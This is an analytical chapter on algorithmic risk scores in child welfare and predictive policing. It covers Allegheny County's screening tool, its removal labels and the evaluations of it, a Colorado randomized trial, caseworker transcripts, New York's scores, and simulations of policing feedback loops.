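### Removal as a stand-in for harm

Allegheny County has given different descriptions of what the score predicts. *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019) gives the outcome as a later foster-care placement, which is what the model estimates. The Department of Human Services' web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, gives it as a child "experiencing harm". These outcomes differ because harm can go undetected and a court can remove a child who would have been safe at home.

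The county's main defence of the label is that a judge orders the removal, after hearing from lawyers for the parents, the child and the county. The county therefore considers removal "reasonably independent" of the agency. The hearing is a real check, but a judge rules only on cases that reach court, and these begin with the agency's investigations. Vaithianathan and colleagues are more cautious than the county and call it a valid concern that the tool may predict how institutions respond to a family instead of the child's underlying risk. They chose removal because true maltreatment rates are very hard, if not impossible, to measure.

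Removal after screening in is also a selective label, because it is recorded only for children whom staff chose to screen in. The developers had 82,211 records of children in referrals, but could train version 2 only on the 45,801 that staff had screened in. Nobody knows what investigating the other 44% would have led to. Screeners may have acted on things that are not in the data, such as how frightened a caller sounded. If so, the investigated families were in more danger than their records suggest, and the model will overstate the risk of families with similar records that staff would have screened out. Statistical corrections require assumptions about how staff chose which referrals to investigate.

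Version 1 also predicted whether a family that staff screened out would be referred again within two years. This label did not depend on an investigation, and the county argued that it was independent of the agency because the calls come from the community. But it was a poor measure of danger. A child could score high because separated parents kept reporting each other during a custody dispute. Screeners also found that high scores often went to cases they did not think worth investigating.

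The developers dropped the re-referral label in version 2. They noted that Black children are most over-represented at the first call, so a model that predicts calls tends to give them higher scores. In hospital records, the re-referral score also appeared to add nothing to the removal score. The change probably brought the tool closer to measuring serious harm, but it left removal as the only label, and removal depends on the agency's own actions.

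### Checking the score against hospital records

Vaithianathan and colleagues tested the tool against an outcome the agency does not decide. They linked the referral data to records from the children's hospital that most local children use, then compared later hospital visits by children in high-risk referrals with those by other referred children. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference, and a higher ratio means the high-risk children were more likely to have visited. The developers included cancer as a check, since there is little reason for a good maltreatment score to predict it.

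| Reason for visit | All children | Black children | Non-Black children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1.73 | 1.41 | 1.89 |
| Abusive injury | 1.46 | 1.23 | 1.60 |
| Suicide | 1.71 | 1.30 | 2.23 |
| Cancer | 1.23 | 0.90 | 1.68 |

This is good evidence that the score contains some information about harm, though it predicts injury less well for Black children. Among non-Black children, a high score predicted cancer about as strongly as it predicted abusive injury, and the 95% interval for cancer, 1.16 to 2.43, excludes 1. That result weakens the developers' conclusion that the tool identifies children at risk of abuse-related injuries only. High scores may partly reflect poor health or frequent hospital use.

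### How a high score could lead to a removal

The score could help produce the removals it predicts. In 2019–20, staff screened in about 82% of children under the high-risk rule and 27% of those with low scores. Suppose each group has 1,000 children and the two groups are in equal danger. If 10% of the children investigated are removed, and no others are, the first group will have 82 removals and the second 27. A model fitted to all 2,000 children would estimate the first group's risk to be about three times as high.

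The developers avoided this error by training only on investigated families. In the example, 10% of investigations end in removal in both groups (82 of 820 and 27 of 270). But the label covers two years, and a family may be referred several times in that period. If a family with a high score usually scores high again, the next call is also more likely to start an investigation. If that second investigation ends in removal, the first score still counts as correct.

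An investigation can also make removal less likely, for instance if a caseworker finds treatment for a parent's addiction. The prediction is then self-negating for some families and self-fulfilling for others, and the removal rate shows only the net result.

None of this could have affected the labels used to train version 2. They came from referrals made between April 2010 and July 2014, which the developers followed until July 31, 2016, the day before the county began using the tool. Those labels still reflect the agency's older habits. If a model were trained on later referrals, the score could have influenced its labels.

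### Hiding the score from investigators

The county's main safeguard is that it shows the score only to call screeners and their supervisors. An investigator who knew that a family had scored 20 might search harder for problems or treat an ambiguous sign as dangerous, and a judge might do the same. The score would then raise the chance of removal even among investigated families. Rittenhouse and colleagues add that screeners work in a central office and investigators in regional ones, so the two groups have little contact.

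This separation may have been incomplete. *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2023) reports that around 2018 the county gave the score to its field screening unit, which visits some homes before staff decide whether to investigate. It also describes a "one caseworker" model, in which a worker who screened in a referral kept the family for the investigation. Some investigators may therefore have known the score. Others could have guessed it, since many high-risk referrals, according to the county, involve older children and allegations that don't sound like abuse or neglect to screening staff.

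Hiding the score doesn't stop it from leading to an investigation, which leaves a record that the tool can use next time. Version 2 counts a child's earlier referrals, the cases the agency has opened and the child's time in foster care. A high score can therefore lead to an investigation and an open case, which may raise the next score even if the family's circumstances haven't changed and the tool hasn't been retrained.

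Some of these effects fade, because many of the counts go back no more than 18 months, and the county said in 2019 that the tool loses access to unfounded reports after a year and 120 days. But a 2018 law lets Pennsylvania counties keep records that the state has deleted. Other variables, such as whether a parent has ever been on juvenile probation, never expire. The developers' report lists the variables but not their weights, so it does not show how much an earlier investigation adds to a later score.

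In 2019 the county was considering whether to share the score more widely, for example with the managers who oversee investigations. It said the existing process still left too many high-risk cases without services, but acknowledged the danger of "reinforcing our own system behavior". Rittenhouse and colleagues wrote in 2026 that investigators and caseworkers still did not have access to the score.

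### Did staff follow the score?

Staff often disagreed with version 1. The county's figures for December 2016 to November 2018 show how often staff screened in neglect referrals in each score category and how often the agency then opened a case.

| Score category | Screened in | Case opened after screening in |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 31% | 35% |
| Medium | 42% | 37% |
| High | 47% | 41% |
| Mandatory | 61% | 45% |
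| No score | 23% | 29% |

Supervisors overrode nearly four in ten "mandatory" screen-ins. The last column gives the score some support, because the county did not show it to the staff who decided whether to open cases. But the agency opened cases for 35% of the investigated families with low scores, only ten percentage points lower than the rate in the mandatory category. The staff could also see much of the family history used to calculate the score.

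Screeners used the tool unevenly. In an early 2017 survey, 72% said they used it at least occasionally, and 11% said they always did. In late 2017, short-staffed screeners began sorting calls by apparent seriousness before running the score. Some calls they had judged minor turned out to have high scores a week or two later.

For a time, a software fault caused the tool to show screeners some wrong scores, which let researchers separate the effect of the score from the effect of the family records behind it. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues' summary, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) found that screeners' decisions had moved closer to the score after its introduction, but that screeners were less likely to follow a wrong score than a correct one. Screeners were evidently using other information too, perhaps from the call or the family's records. The fault affected few referrals, and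 most of the wrong scores were close to the correct ones, so the episode can't show how staff would react to a large error.

### The Stanford evaluations

The county hired researchers at Stanford University to evaluate the tool but decided against a randomized trial, mainly for practical reasons. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019), in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool*, compared about 31,000 children referred in the 19 months before version 1 with about 34,000 referred after its introduction. They counted a decision to screen in as accurate if the agency then took further action or if someone reported the child again within 60 days.

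By this measure, accuracy rose after the county introduced the tool, but part of the gain faded, and faster for Black children. Accuracy may have fallen slightly for children whom staff screened out, mostly those aged four to six. The county had just stopped requiring a home visit for many referrals involving that age group, which may explain the change. The evaluators found no sign that individual screeners had become more consistent, but only 11 had handled enough referrals to compare.

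The 2023 evaluation compared the period before the tool with the year starting in October 2019, when the default rules were stronger. Before the tool, staff screened in 51% of the children who would have fallen under the high-risk rule, and in the later year they screened in 82%. For the low-risk rule, the rate fell from 31% to 19%. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince concluded that the score and the policy changes around it had modestly improved accuracy.

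The score itself may have helped produce part of the evaluators' evidence. After a neglect investigation, the chance of another referral within 180 days fell by 1.2 percentage points, but the chance of a referral that staff screened in rose by 3.8 points. The evaluators took this to mean that the tool had flagged the right families. But the tool also scores the second referral, so a family whose score stayed high would be investigated more often even if the score were unrelated to danger. The county had also changed how it handled new reports about families with open cases.

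The fall in removals is also hard to attribute to the tool. Removals within 180 days of a neglect investigation fell by 33%, but they fell by the same percentage after abuse investigations, which the agency decides to start without using the score. The COVID-19 pandemic began midway through the period, and the evaluators caution that they cannot separate the tool's effect from those of the pandemic and other policy changes.

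### Racial gaps in investigation and removal

About 13.5% of Allegheny County's population is Black, but half of its referrals involve a Black child. Rittenhouse and colleagues studied 79,725 neglect referrals made between January 2010 and September 2019 to see whether the tool had widened or narrowed racial gaps in what happened next. Rittenhouse's two co-authors, Emily Putnam-Hornstein and Rhema Vaithianathan, disclose in the paper that they helped build the tool and still work with the county.

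For decisions to investigate, the study compares the change for referrals involving Black children with the change for those involving White children:

Effect on the gap = (Black rate after − Black rate before) − (White rate after − White rate before)

Before the tool was introduced, staff were 10.9 percentage points more likely to screen in a referral involving a Black child than one involving a White child. Afterwards, the rate fell by 4.0 points for Black children and 0.7 points for White children, so the gap narrowed by 3.3 points, or about 31%. This comparison assumes that the two rates would have moved in parallel without the tool. The gap narrowed most among high-risk referrals, by 6.0 points, which suggests that the default rule caused much of the narrowing.

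For removals, abuse referrals can serve as a second comparison group. The county must investigate all of them, so any change in their racial gap should come from something other than the score. From 2015 to 2019, the gap in removals within three months fell by about 1.8 points for neglect referrals and 0.1 points for abuse referrals. The tool's estimated effect is the difference, a reduction of 1.7 points, or 48% of the earlier 3.5-point gap. The 95% interval runs from a reduction of about 3.5 points to an increase of 0.1, so the estimate is not statistically significant at the 5% level. The simpler comparison, without the abuse referrals, gives a reduction of 1.9 points and is much more precise, but it relies on a stronger assumption.

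Abuse referrals are a useful comparison, but they can't rule out a policy change that affected only neglect referrals. The paper reports no other known change in screening or investigation related to the timing of the tool's launch. But the Stanford evaluators list several that accompanied the launch, including the new rules on home visits before screening. These changes would bias the result only if they affected Black and White families differently, which nobody has shown.

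It is also unclear whether the narrower gap in screening lasted. Rittenhouse and colleagues found that the overall gap fell sharply in 2016 and then rebounded, although the reduction among high-risk referrals persisted. In the 2023 Stanford evaluation, the unadjusted gap between Black and White children grew from about 7 points before the tool to 13 the following year, but it narrowed from 5.0 points to 3.4 when the evaluators adjusted for the children's scores, ages and histories.

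Both results can be right, because if more Black children have high scores and staff follow high scores more closely, the overall gap can widen even as staff treat children with the same score more equally. Adjusting for the score is fair only if the score measures danger equally well for both groups, and critics of the tool dispute that it does.

Rittenhouse and colleagues argue that decisions also became more accurate. They count a false negative when staff screen out a referral and a child is removed from home within six months. False negatives fell from 1.50% to 1.17% of referrals involving White children, and from 3.02% to 2.70% of those involving Black children. False positives, which are investigations with no removal within six months, fell slightly for both groups.

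These error rates depend on whether a child was removed, which is the disputed label. If the agency first leaves a family alone and later wrongly removes the child, the study counts the first decision as the mistake. The study acknowledges that removals can be biased or mistaken, but argues that the tool is unlikely to have changed how often this happens.

A general decline in removals could also have reduced false negatives. Among abuse referrals, the share that led to removal within six months fell by about a quarter for White children and a fifth for Black children. False negatives fell by 22% and 11% respectively, no more than one would expect from a general decline. The improvement was concentrated in high-risk referrals, as one would expect if the default rule was working, but most removals also occur in that group. False positives fell partly because the agency investigated fewer families.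 They fell further under an alternative definition based on whether investigators confirmed an allegation, but confirmation is also a decision by the agency.

### The critics' case and the county's replies

The political scientist Virginia Eubanks made the best-known case against the tool in *Automating Inequality* (2018), arguing that it wrongly treats signs of poverty as signs of bad parenting. She argued that referrals and removals are poor measures of maltreatment, and that the county has far more data on families who depend on public services than on those who can pay for private help. A poor family's drug treatment may therefore appear in the data while a wealthier family's does not.

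The county replied that using public services does not automatically raise a score, and that for 45% of families, receiving public benefits had lowered it. Version 2 no longer uses benefit records, because the data had changed. It still uses the poverty rate of the family's neighbourhood and whether Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, paid for the child's birth. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite research suggesting that poverty itself increases maltreatment. If so, these variables may help predict maltreatment. They may also identify families whom teachers, doctors and officials watch more closely, and training a model on removals cannot separate higher risk from closer scrutiny.

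Gerchick and colleagues (2023) examined the tool's design and argued that choices presented as technical were policy decisions. They objected to using variables a family can never change, such as a past stay in jail, and to scoring a household by its highest-scoring child. Scoring this way can add to racial gaps because referrals involving Black children tend to include more children.

Cheng and colleagues (2022) found that the gap between the screen-in rates of Black and White children would have been 20% if staff had simply followed the score, whereas it was 9% with staff making the decisions. This is compatible with the finding that the tool narrowed the gap, because the two studies make different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compared staff using the score with the score alone, while Rittenhouse and colleagues compared staff using the score with staff who had no score. Staff and score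 together may produce a smaller gap than either would alone. Rittenhouse and colleagues call the score-only comparison purely theoretical, because the county never meant the tool to work without people. That comparison becomes more relevant as default rules grow stronger and overrides become rarer.

The county's broader reply is that the tool should be judged against the earlier process, in which screeners made hurried decisions from the same records with little consistency. That is a reasonable standard for deciding whether to keep the tool. But a comparison that counts removals as correct answers can show only that staff have become better at anticipating removals. To find out whether children are safer, researchers need to measure an outcome that the agency does not decide and compare similar children whose cases were handled with and without the score, as in a later randomized trial of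 a similar tool in Colorado.

Allegheny County still uses the tool and has advised other places that are considering one. Oregon, however, stopped using its own screening algorithm, and California dropped plans for one, partly over concerns about race. Rittenhouse and others are now studying children close to the cut-off for Allegheny's high-risk rule, much as researchers did with Wisconsin's dropout label. Because the rule makes an investigation more likely, their study could show how an investigation itself affects a child.

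## A randomized trial of showing workers a child-welfare score

Allegheny County decided against a randomized trial of its score, but a large county in Colorado ran one from November 2020 to March 2022. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) used hospital records to test whether children were safer when the workers deciding whether to investigate could see a risk score. The paper's February 2026 version corrects two results from earlier drafts.

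### How the trial worked

Each weekday morning, three or four teams of about five social workers review the county's new reports of possible maltreatment. A worker reads out the allegation, others look up the family's history, and the team talks until everyone agrees whether to screen in the family. The teams screen in about 30% of reports.

Rhema Vaithianathan's research centre developed the score. Like Allegheny's, it predicts removal within two years on a scale from 1 to 20. The chance of removal ranges from below 0.5% at a score of 1 to 48% at a score of 20. The score has an AUC of 0.76. It depends mostly on the household's past contact with the agency and does not use the new allegation, so a child in a first report of sexual abuse could score low even though state law requires an investigation.

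The first time a household was reported, the software randomly assigned its score to be shown or hidden, and it kept that assignment for any later reports. Otherwise, many of the families reported most often would eventually have had a score shown, making the two groups less distinct. The analysis covers 4,681 children in 2,832 referrals. Teams could ignore the score, but they wrote it in their notes for at least 73% of the children who had one available. Investigators did not receive the score, though they could have found it in those notes.

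A coding error overwrote some of the random assignments, and the researchers dropped the 238 affected children. A later attempt to fix the error moved 80 children from the group whose scores were hidden to the group whose scores were shown. If none of those 80 had gone on to have a relevant hospital visit, the main estimate would shrink by about a fifth and lose statistical significance.

### Fewer hospital visits

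As in Allegheny County, removals are a poor test of the score because they depend on which families the agency investigates. Hospital visits are a stronger test because the agency doesn't decide when a child is injured, and hospital staff don't take part in the team's discussion.

Grimon and Mills counted six kinds of visit linked to maltreatment, anywhere in the state, starting 30 days after the referral. The table gives visits per 100 children, with 95% intervals calculated from the paper's standard errors. One visit can count in several rows.

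| Type of visit | Score hidden | Change when shown | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-priority (such as emergencies) | 54.3 | −6.9 | −15.3 to +1.5 |
| Injury | 16.6 | −3.4 | −7.1 to +0.3 |
| Avoidable emergency visit | 13.7 | −1.6 | −4.9 to +1.7 |
| Substance exposure or abuse | 7.9 | −3.4 | −6.9 to +0.1 |
| Assault or self-harm | 1.5 | −0.5 | −1.2 to +0.2 |
| Maltreatment diagnosed by a doctor | 1.2 | −0.2 | −0.9 to +0.5 |

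The paper's headline figure is a 21% fall in injury visits, but the interval runs from a 43% fall to a 2% rise. All six estimates are in the same direction. When the researchers combined them into one index of harm, it fell by 0.05 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.10 to just above zero. They had preregistered the six outcomes but not the method of combining them. Most of the other methods they tried gave similar results, with p-values between about 0.045 and 0.10.

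The reduction was clearest in the most extreme cases. The share of children in the worst 1% of the index fell from 1.5% to about 0.6%, a drop of 0.9 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 1.5). This was not a registered outcome either. Together, the results are fairly good evidence that showing the score reduced harm, but weak evidence about how much.

Several things besides maltreatment can affect hospital visits. Most childhood injuries are accidents, which add noise. An investigator may send a child to a doctor, so the count starts after 30 days, though starting it immediately or after 60 days makes little difference. Parents who fear another report might also avoid hospitals. The share of children with any hospital visit was almost the same in both groups, about 41%, which is somewhat reassuring, but the data can't exclude a change of three or four percentage points.

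The agency could not have detected the benefit from its own records. The estimated change in the share of children removed from their homes was +0.3 percentage points (interval −1.2 to +1.7), from a base of 3.5%. The estimated change in the share reported again was −1.8 points (interval −5.7 to +2.1). The study was too small to detect even fairly large effects on removals.

The children with hidden scores also served as a holdout group, since their cases were deliberately handled without the score and it could not affect their outcomes. In this group, harm rose steadily with the score, so the score does contain information about danger. Showing the score appears to have helped children in the top fifth of scores the most. If so, the prediction was partly self-negating, and anyone who tested the score only on children whose teams had seen it would underestimate how well it predicts harm.

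### Investigations did not follow the score

The teams achieved this without investigating more high-scoring children or increasing the total number of investigations. Teams without the score were about as likely to investigate a low-scoring child as a high-scoring one, and seeing the score changed this very little.

An earlier draft reported that teams with the score became slightly less likely to investigate high-scoring children. Grimon and Mills have withdrawn that result, which came from including 544 children whose reports went to an overflow group that did not use the tool.

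A team can have good reasons not to follow the score. The law requires investigating some allegations and forbids investigating others, whatever the family's history. Another visit might also add little, because many high-scoring children already have an open case, and the agency had investigated 30% of those with the highest scores within the past year.

Teams that saw the score seem to have chosen different children at a given score. Among children whom teams screened out, later harm was 0.06 standard deviations lower when the team had seen the score (95% interval from 0.13 lower to 0.01 higher). Since chance decided which teams saw it, those teams were probably better at recognizing children who could safely be left alone. Investigators also found injuries on 11% of the children screened in with the score, compared with 6% of those screened in without it. The agency records these injuries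 itself, but most investigators probably didn't know the score.

Better selection can explain the fall in harm only if investigations protect children. If the screened-out 70% were 0.06 standard deviations safer to begin with, the other 30% must have been about 0.14 more at risk. Yet harm fell by 0.05 across all the children, so those screened in ended up slightly better off than their counterparts in the other group. Investigations, or the help that followed them, would have had to more than offset the extra risk. This is plausible, but the trial did not measure the effect of an investigation directly.

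Grimon and Mills think the score helped by summarizing a family's history, so the team could focus on the new allegation and on what had changed. The teams' notes offer some support for this. Words about time, such as "new" and "prior", appeared for 69% of children with the score and 65% without it, and mentions of siblings or custody rose by a similar amount. The benefits were also concentrated in complicated cases, including those where the notes expressed uncertainty. The researchers suggest that workers may have considered how much an investigation would help a child as well as how much danger the child was in. They can't rule out that any number on the screen would have helped by reminding workers to think about family history.

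### Racial gaps in the trial

When the score was hidden, teams screened in Black children about 20 percentage points more often than other children. The gap was 13 points smaller when teams could see the score, but the 95% interval runs from 34 points smaller to 8 points larger.

The change was greater among children with below-median scores, where the gap fell from 43 points to 2. (The paper's text gives the first figure as 60 points, but its regression results give 43.) The interval for this reduction runs from 5 to 75 points. Only 170 children in the trial were recorded as Black, and some of the groups in this comparison may contain as few as 23. The preregistered analysis, which uses the exact score instead of splitting children at the median, gives a smaller estimate that is not statistically significant.

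The gap in hospital harm between Black children and others also narrowed, by an estimated 0.23 standard deviations, but the interval runs from a reduction of about 1.0 to an increase of 0.5. Gaps for Hispanic children, girls and children from low-income families narrowed too, but not significantly. Earlier drafts reported a highly significant result for the four groups combined, but this was due to a software error. The trial found no sign that the score widened racial gaps, but it was too small to show that the score narrowed them.

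### What caseworkers said about the scores

*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) uses verbatim transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, covering 207 reports. These transcripts are more complete than notes written during a meeting, which leave out most of the conversation. The recordings came from a separate randomized trial of a similar score from the same research centre. For a randomly chosen subset of the reports, the team could open the score after its first discussion and was then supposed to take it into account.

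Caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores but found the rest of little use. One called a 12 "a very neutral number", and another described middling scores as "useless". The screen also showed the chance of removal at each score, which could have helped, but the teams discussed only the 1-to-20 score.

Teams took a score that matched their view as confirmation and moved on, but when a score didn't match, the caseworkers usually looked for a fault in it. They argued that it gave too much weight to old history, was too sensitive to particular factors such as alcohol, or lacked context. One team screened out a child with a score of 19 because the agency had already investigated the earlier concerns. Some of these criticisms were sound, since the score did not account for the new report. Others were guesses by people who had received three hours of training, which some admitted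 skimming.

Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision. In one, a score of 16 led a team to reconsider unexplained cuts on a child. In the other, a score of 20 prompted a caseworker to alert colleagues who were already dealing with the family. Across all the reports, the researchers found no significant association between the score and the decision to investigate.

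That last result is weaker evidence than it looks, because Grimon and Mills also found almost no association between scores and investigations, yet showing workers the score in their trial appears to have reduced harm. The transcripts are more persuasive because they record teams explaining why they would not change their minds. But the transcripts come from one county soon after it introduced the tool, and the caseworkers knew that researchers were recording them.

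The timing of the score may partly explain why the two counties' results differ, though nobody has tested this. Douglas County teams saw the score after they had formed a view, which they could then defend. In the other county, teams saw the score before deliberating, so it could influence which questions they asked.

### Why similar scores have different effects

How strongly a score affects the outcomes it predicts depends on how much it changes what staff do. Under Allegheny County's high-risk rule, the share of children investigated rose from 51% to 82%. If the tool caused the whole rise and 10% of investigations end in removal, there would be 310 extra investigations and 31 extra removals for every 1,000 children under the rule. In the Colorado trial, teams did not investigate more high-scoring children, so the same calculation gives no extra removals. Developers who retrained these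 two closely related models on later removals would face a serious problem in Allegheny County but perhaps almost none in the Colorado county.

Staff in Northampton County responded differently again. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomized evaluation of 4,752 referrals in which supervisors received a score alongside the usual records. Showing the score increased foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, with little change for the others, and reduced later reports of maltreatment. The families may well have benefited, but a model retrained on the county's foster-care placements would be trained partly on the effects of its own scores.

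Feedback can also change within one office even if the model stays the same. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), a study of a child-abuse hotline, found that less experienced workers' decisions matched the score more closely than those of senior workers who had done the job before the tool was introduced. The score could therefore gain influence as senior staff leave, even if no one plans it.

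Averages across many offices can hide these effects. Eiermann (2024), in *Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact*, studied 121 counties in eight states and found that adopting risk-scoring tools reduced confirmed maltreatment among investigated children by around 1%. An average that small could reflect large effects in a few counties and none in the rest.

### New York City's scores

New York City's child-welfare agency, the Administration for Children's Services (ACS), uses risk scores after an investigation has begun. According to the Social Science Research Council's *Biomedical Surveillance in the Child Welfare System*, ACS built two models with help from academic consultants after two children died, and trained the models on cases from 2009 to 2017.

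The Markup's *The NYC Algorithm Deciding Which Families Are Under Watch for Child Abuse* (2025) describes a system that uses 279 variables and is based on cases from 2013 and 2014 that ended in severe harm to a child. The variables include past involvement with the Administration for Children's Services (ACS), the family's neighbourhood, the mother's age and the caretaker's mental health.

A high score brings closer supervision. The Social Science Research Council lists three uses, drawing partly on the city's own disclosures:

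- ACS uses the scores to decide how closely to monitor a family during an investigation.
- It classes families as high or low risk when judging whether they are ready to leave preventive services, which are meant to keep children safely at home.
- It compares families' scores with their outcomes to evaluate the organizations it pays to provide services.

In the first use, closer monitoring may uncover problems that staff would have missed in a family with a lower score. Investigators in Allegheny County and in the Colorado trial were not shown the score, a precaution meant to avoid this risk. In the third use, an organization will appear to achieve better results than it does if the score overstates the risk of the families it serves.

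No published evaluation appears to have tested whether the scores make children in New York safer or lead to more removals, though ACS may have studied this internally. Washington (2026), a doctoral candidate at the City University of New York, examined how one of the models works and how Black parents experience it, rather than these outcomes.

Outsiders would find an evaluation difficult. Defector's *New York's Use of AI for Family Policing*, a highly critical article, reports that ACS now has six algorithms and that the city's yearly disclosures don't explain in detail what data they were trained on or how caseworkers use them. The Colorado trial suggests that the missing detail about caseworkers' use matters as much as the missing detail about training data, because a score's effect on families can't be inferred from the model alone.

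## Crime forecasts that learn from their own patrols: the model of the loop

Crime forecasts that direct patrols can create the loop described earlier, in which closer scrutiny adds records that lead to more scrutiny. The research on how this loop works consists of simulations and mathematical proofs, which show what would happen under stated assumptions but not how strong the loop is in any real police force.

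How patrols affect crime records depends on how incidents enter those records. Discovered incidents are crimes recorded because police were present, such as drug possession that an officer finds on patrol. Reported incidents are crimes that residents tell the police about, such as burglaries. Moving a patrol directly changes the number of discovered incidents, but residents can report a crime wherever the officers are.

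### PredPol's aftershock formula

The best-known forecasting system is PredPol, from an American company of the same name. It borrows its formula from the study of earthquakes, in which one shock makes others nearby more likely for a while. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, describe the version that police in Los Angeles and in Kent, England, tried out. It divides the map into boxes 150 metres square and estimates the crime rate in each box from the times of earlier crimes there:

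λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

- λ(t) is the expected number of crimes per day in the box at time t.
- μ is the background rate, which reflects how much crime the box has had over the past 365 days.
- tᵢ is the time of an earlier recorded crime in the box, and the sum Σ adds one term for each such crime.
- θ is the average number of further crimes that each crime directly sets off.
- ω is the speed at which this effect fades.

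Suppose θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.1 per day. A burglary then immediately raises the box's forecast by 0.02 crimes per day. This increase halves about every week and adds up to 0.2 extra forecast crimes. If the background rate was 0.01 per day, one burglary initially triples the forecast. The burglary also raises μ for as long as it stays in the year's data.

In Los Angeles, the software re-estimated these numbers every morning from records of burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles. Officers received a map of the 20 boxes with the highest rates and patrolled them when they had time.

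The formula does not include police activity. Mohler and colleagues acknowledge that police may interrupt a run of aftershocks and that the model does not account for this. The formula also omits the hours officers spend in a box, so ten records produced by heavy patrolling count the same as ten produced by a spree of thefts.

### Oakland's drug records

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, applied the formula to police records of drug crime in Oakland, California. To measure drug crime without relying on police data, they created a synthetic population that matched the city's demographics and used a 2011 national health survey to estimate how many drug users lived in each part of the city.

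By this estimate, drug use was spread across Oakland roughly in line with population. Drug arrests were concentrated around West Oakland and International Boulevard, two largely non-White and low-income areas with about 200 times as many drug arrests as places outside them. When Lum and Isaac ran the formula for each day of 2011, it mostly flagged places that were already over-represented in the police records. If police had followed its predictions, they would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of White residents, although the two groups had about the same estimated drug use.

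The simulated patrols added nothing to the records, so that result shows a forecast reproducing a skew already in the data, not a loop. Lum and Isaac then assumed that officers would find 20% more crime wherever the forecast sent them, and fed the extra incidents into the next day's forecast. Over the simulated year, the gap in predicted crime rates between targeted and other areas grew much wider than it had without the extra incidents.

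The 20% increase was an assumption. It also limited the loop, because recorded crime in a targeted area could never exceed 1.2 times its original level. The simulation therefore shows that the loop can start, but not how strong it would become.

The survey baseline has a weakness too, because it places drug crimes where users live. *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, replies that most drug use happens indoors and that about 65% of the incidents concerned possession. It concedes that dealing is less likely to happen near home, so dealing may be more concentrated than the baseline suggests. The loop does not depend on the baseline, however. Even if the original records were a fair sample of all drug crime, adding incidents only where police go would make them unrepresentative.

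### The objection that PredPol does not forecast drug crime

Andrew Guthrie Ferguson, who researches predictive policing, called the Oakland study hypothetical in The Appeal's *The Truth About Predictive Policing and Race* (2018). He pointed out that PredPol does not forecast drug crime or use arrests, and that Oakland's police do not use PredPol. The Markup (2021) also noted that the study did not involve PredPol's actual predictions.

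Lum and Isaac answered in The Appeal's *Setting the Record Straight on Predictive Policing and Race*. They had chosen drug crime because they could compare the police records with the health survey, and a similar comparison is harder to find for burglary or violence. Their argument was about police records in general, which depend on police strategy and residents' trust as well as on crime. Their data also included drug incidents that did not lead to an arrest.

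They added that forecasting drug crime was a real prospect. A US government forecasting contest with $1.2 million in prizes had a category that included drug offences, and a team led by a PredPol co-founder won several of the prizes. Oakland had budgeted $158,400 for PredPol before its police department cancelled the plan. *Human in the Loop* (Isaac, 2018) cites emails from 2012 and 2013 in which the company's lobbyist told San Francisco police that its predictions included drug crimes.

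This reply answers the objection that the danger is imaginary, but it leaves open how strong the loop would be for burglary. A burglary usually has a victim who calls the police, which is rare for drug possession. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) cites estimates that victims and witnesses account for around 80% of crime reports and police on the scene for about 6%.

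PredPol's developers rely on the difference between reported crime and arrests. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, accept that a loop may be possible with drug arrests. They argue that any loop with reported crime would lead police towards places where residents are calling for help. They say that "pessimism may be warranted" if a force switches to data on arrests or on offences that officers can choose whether to pursue.

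### Two areas and an urn

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2018), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, worked out the long-run outcome of such a loop. In their model, one officer patrols either area A or area B each day. An urn holds one ball for every recorded incident, in a different colour for each area. Each morning the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the area it stands for. If the officer discovers a crime there, the urn gains another ball of that colour. An area's share of the balls is therefore both its forecast share of crime and its chance of being patrolled.

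The goal is for an area with 60% of the crime to get 60% of the patrols. The model makes this goal as easy as possible to reach by assuming that officers discover crime at its true rate wherever they go.

**Equal crime rates.** Suppose both areas have the same rate, λ, and the urn holds n_A balls for A and n_B for B. The chance that the next new ball belongs to A is:

n_A λ / (n_A λ + n_B λ) = n_A / (n_A + n_B)

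Because the crime rate cancels out, new records on average repeat the split in the old ones, and the patrols do not tend towards an even division. Ensign and colleagues use an existing theorem about urns to show that the long-run share is a random draw from a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting numbers of balls.

If the urn starts with one ball for each area, every final split of patrols is equally likely. A longer history reduces the role of chance but preserves any error in the records. The two Oakland areas with the most recorded drug incidents started with 609 and 379. Even if their true rates were equal, the first area would keep receiving about 62% of patrols indefinitely, give or take three percentage points.

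Now suppose that crime rates differ, and a patrol discovers a crime 10% of the time in A and 11% of the time in B. B has 11/21 of the crime, or 52.4%, and should get the same share of the patrols. If the officer starts by visiting both areas equally often, B produces 52.4% of the discoveries. But once B gets 52.4% of the patrols, it produces 54.8% of the discoveries, because it has more crime and more visits. B's share of discoveries always exceeds its share of patrols, so the split can settle only when B gets every patrol. Ensign and colleagues prove that this eventually happens, whatever the starting numbers.

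"Eventually" can be an extremely long time. In this urn, A's records grow only slightly more slowly than B's, roughly in line with B's records raised to the power 10/11. Starting from an even split, B would need about 31 billion times its original number of records before it received 90% of the patrols. The proof establishes the direction of the loop, but with rates this close it is little help in predicting what happens over any period that matters to a police force.

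The loop runs faster when the rates are further apart or when old records drop out, as they do from PredPol's one-year window. Ensign and colleagues simulated limited memory by giving each ball a 1% chance of being removed each day. Using estimated drug-use rates for the two Oakland areas, they found that patrols converged on the busier area within 1,000 simulated days.

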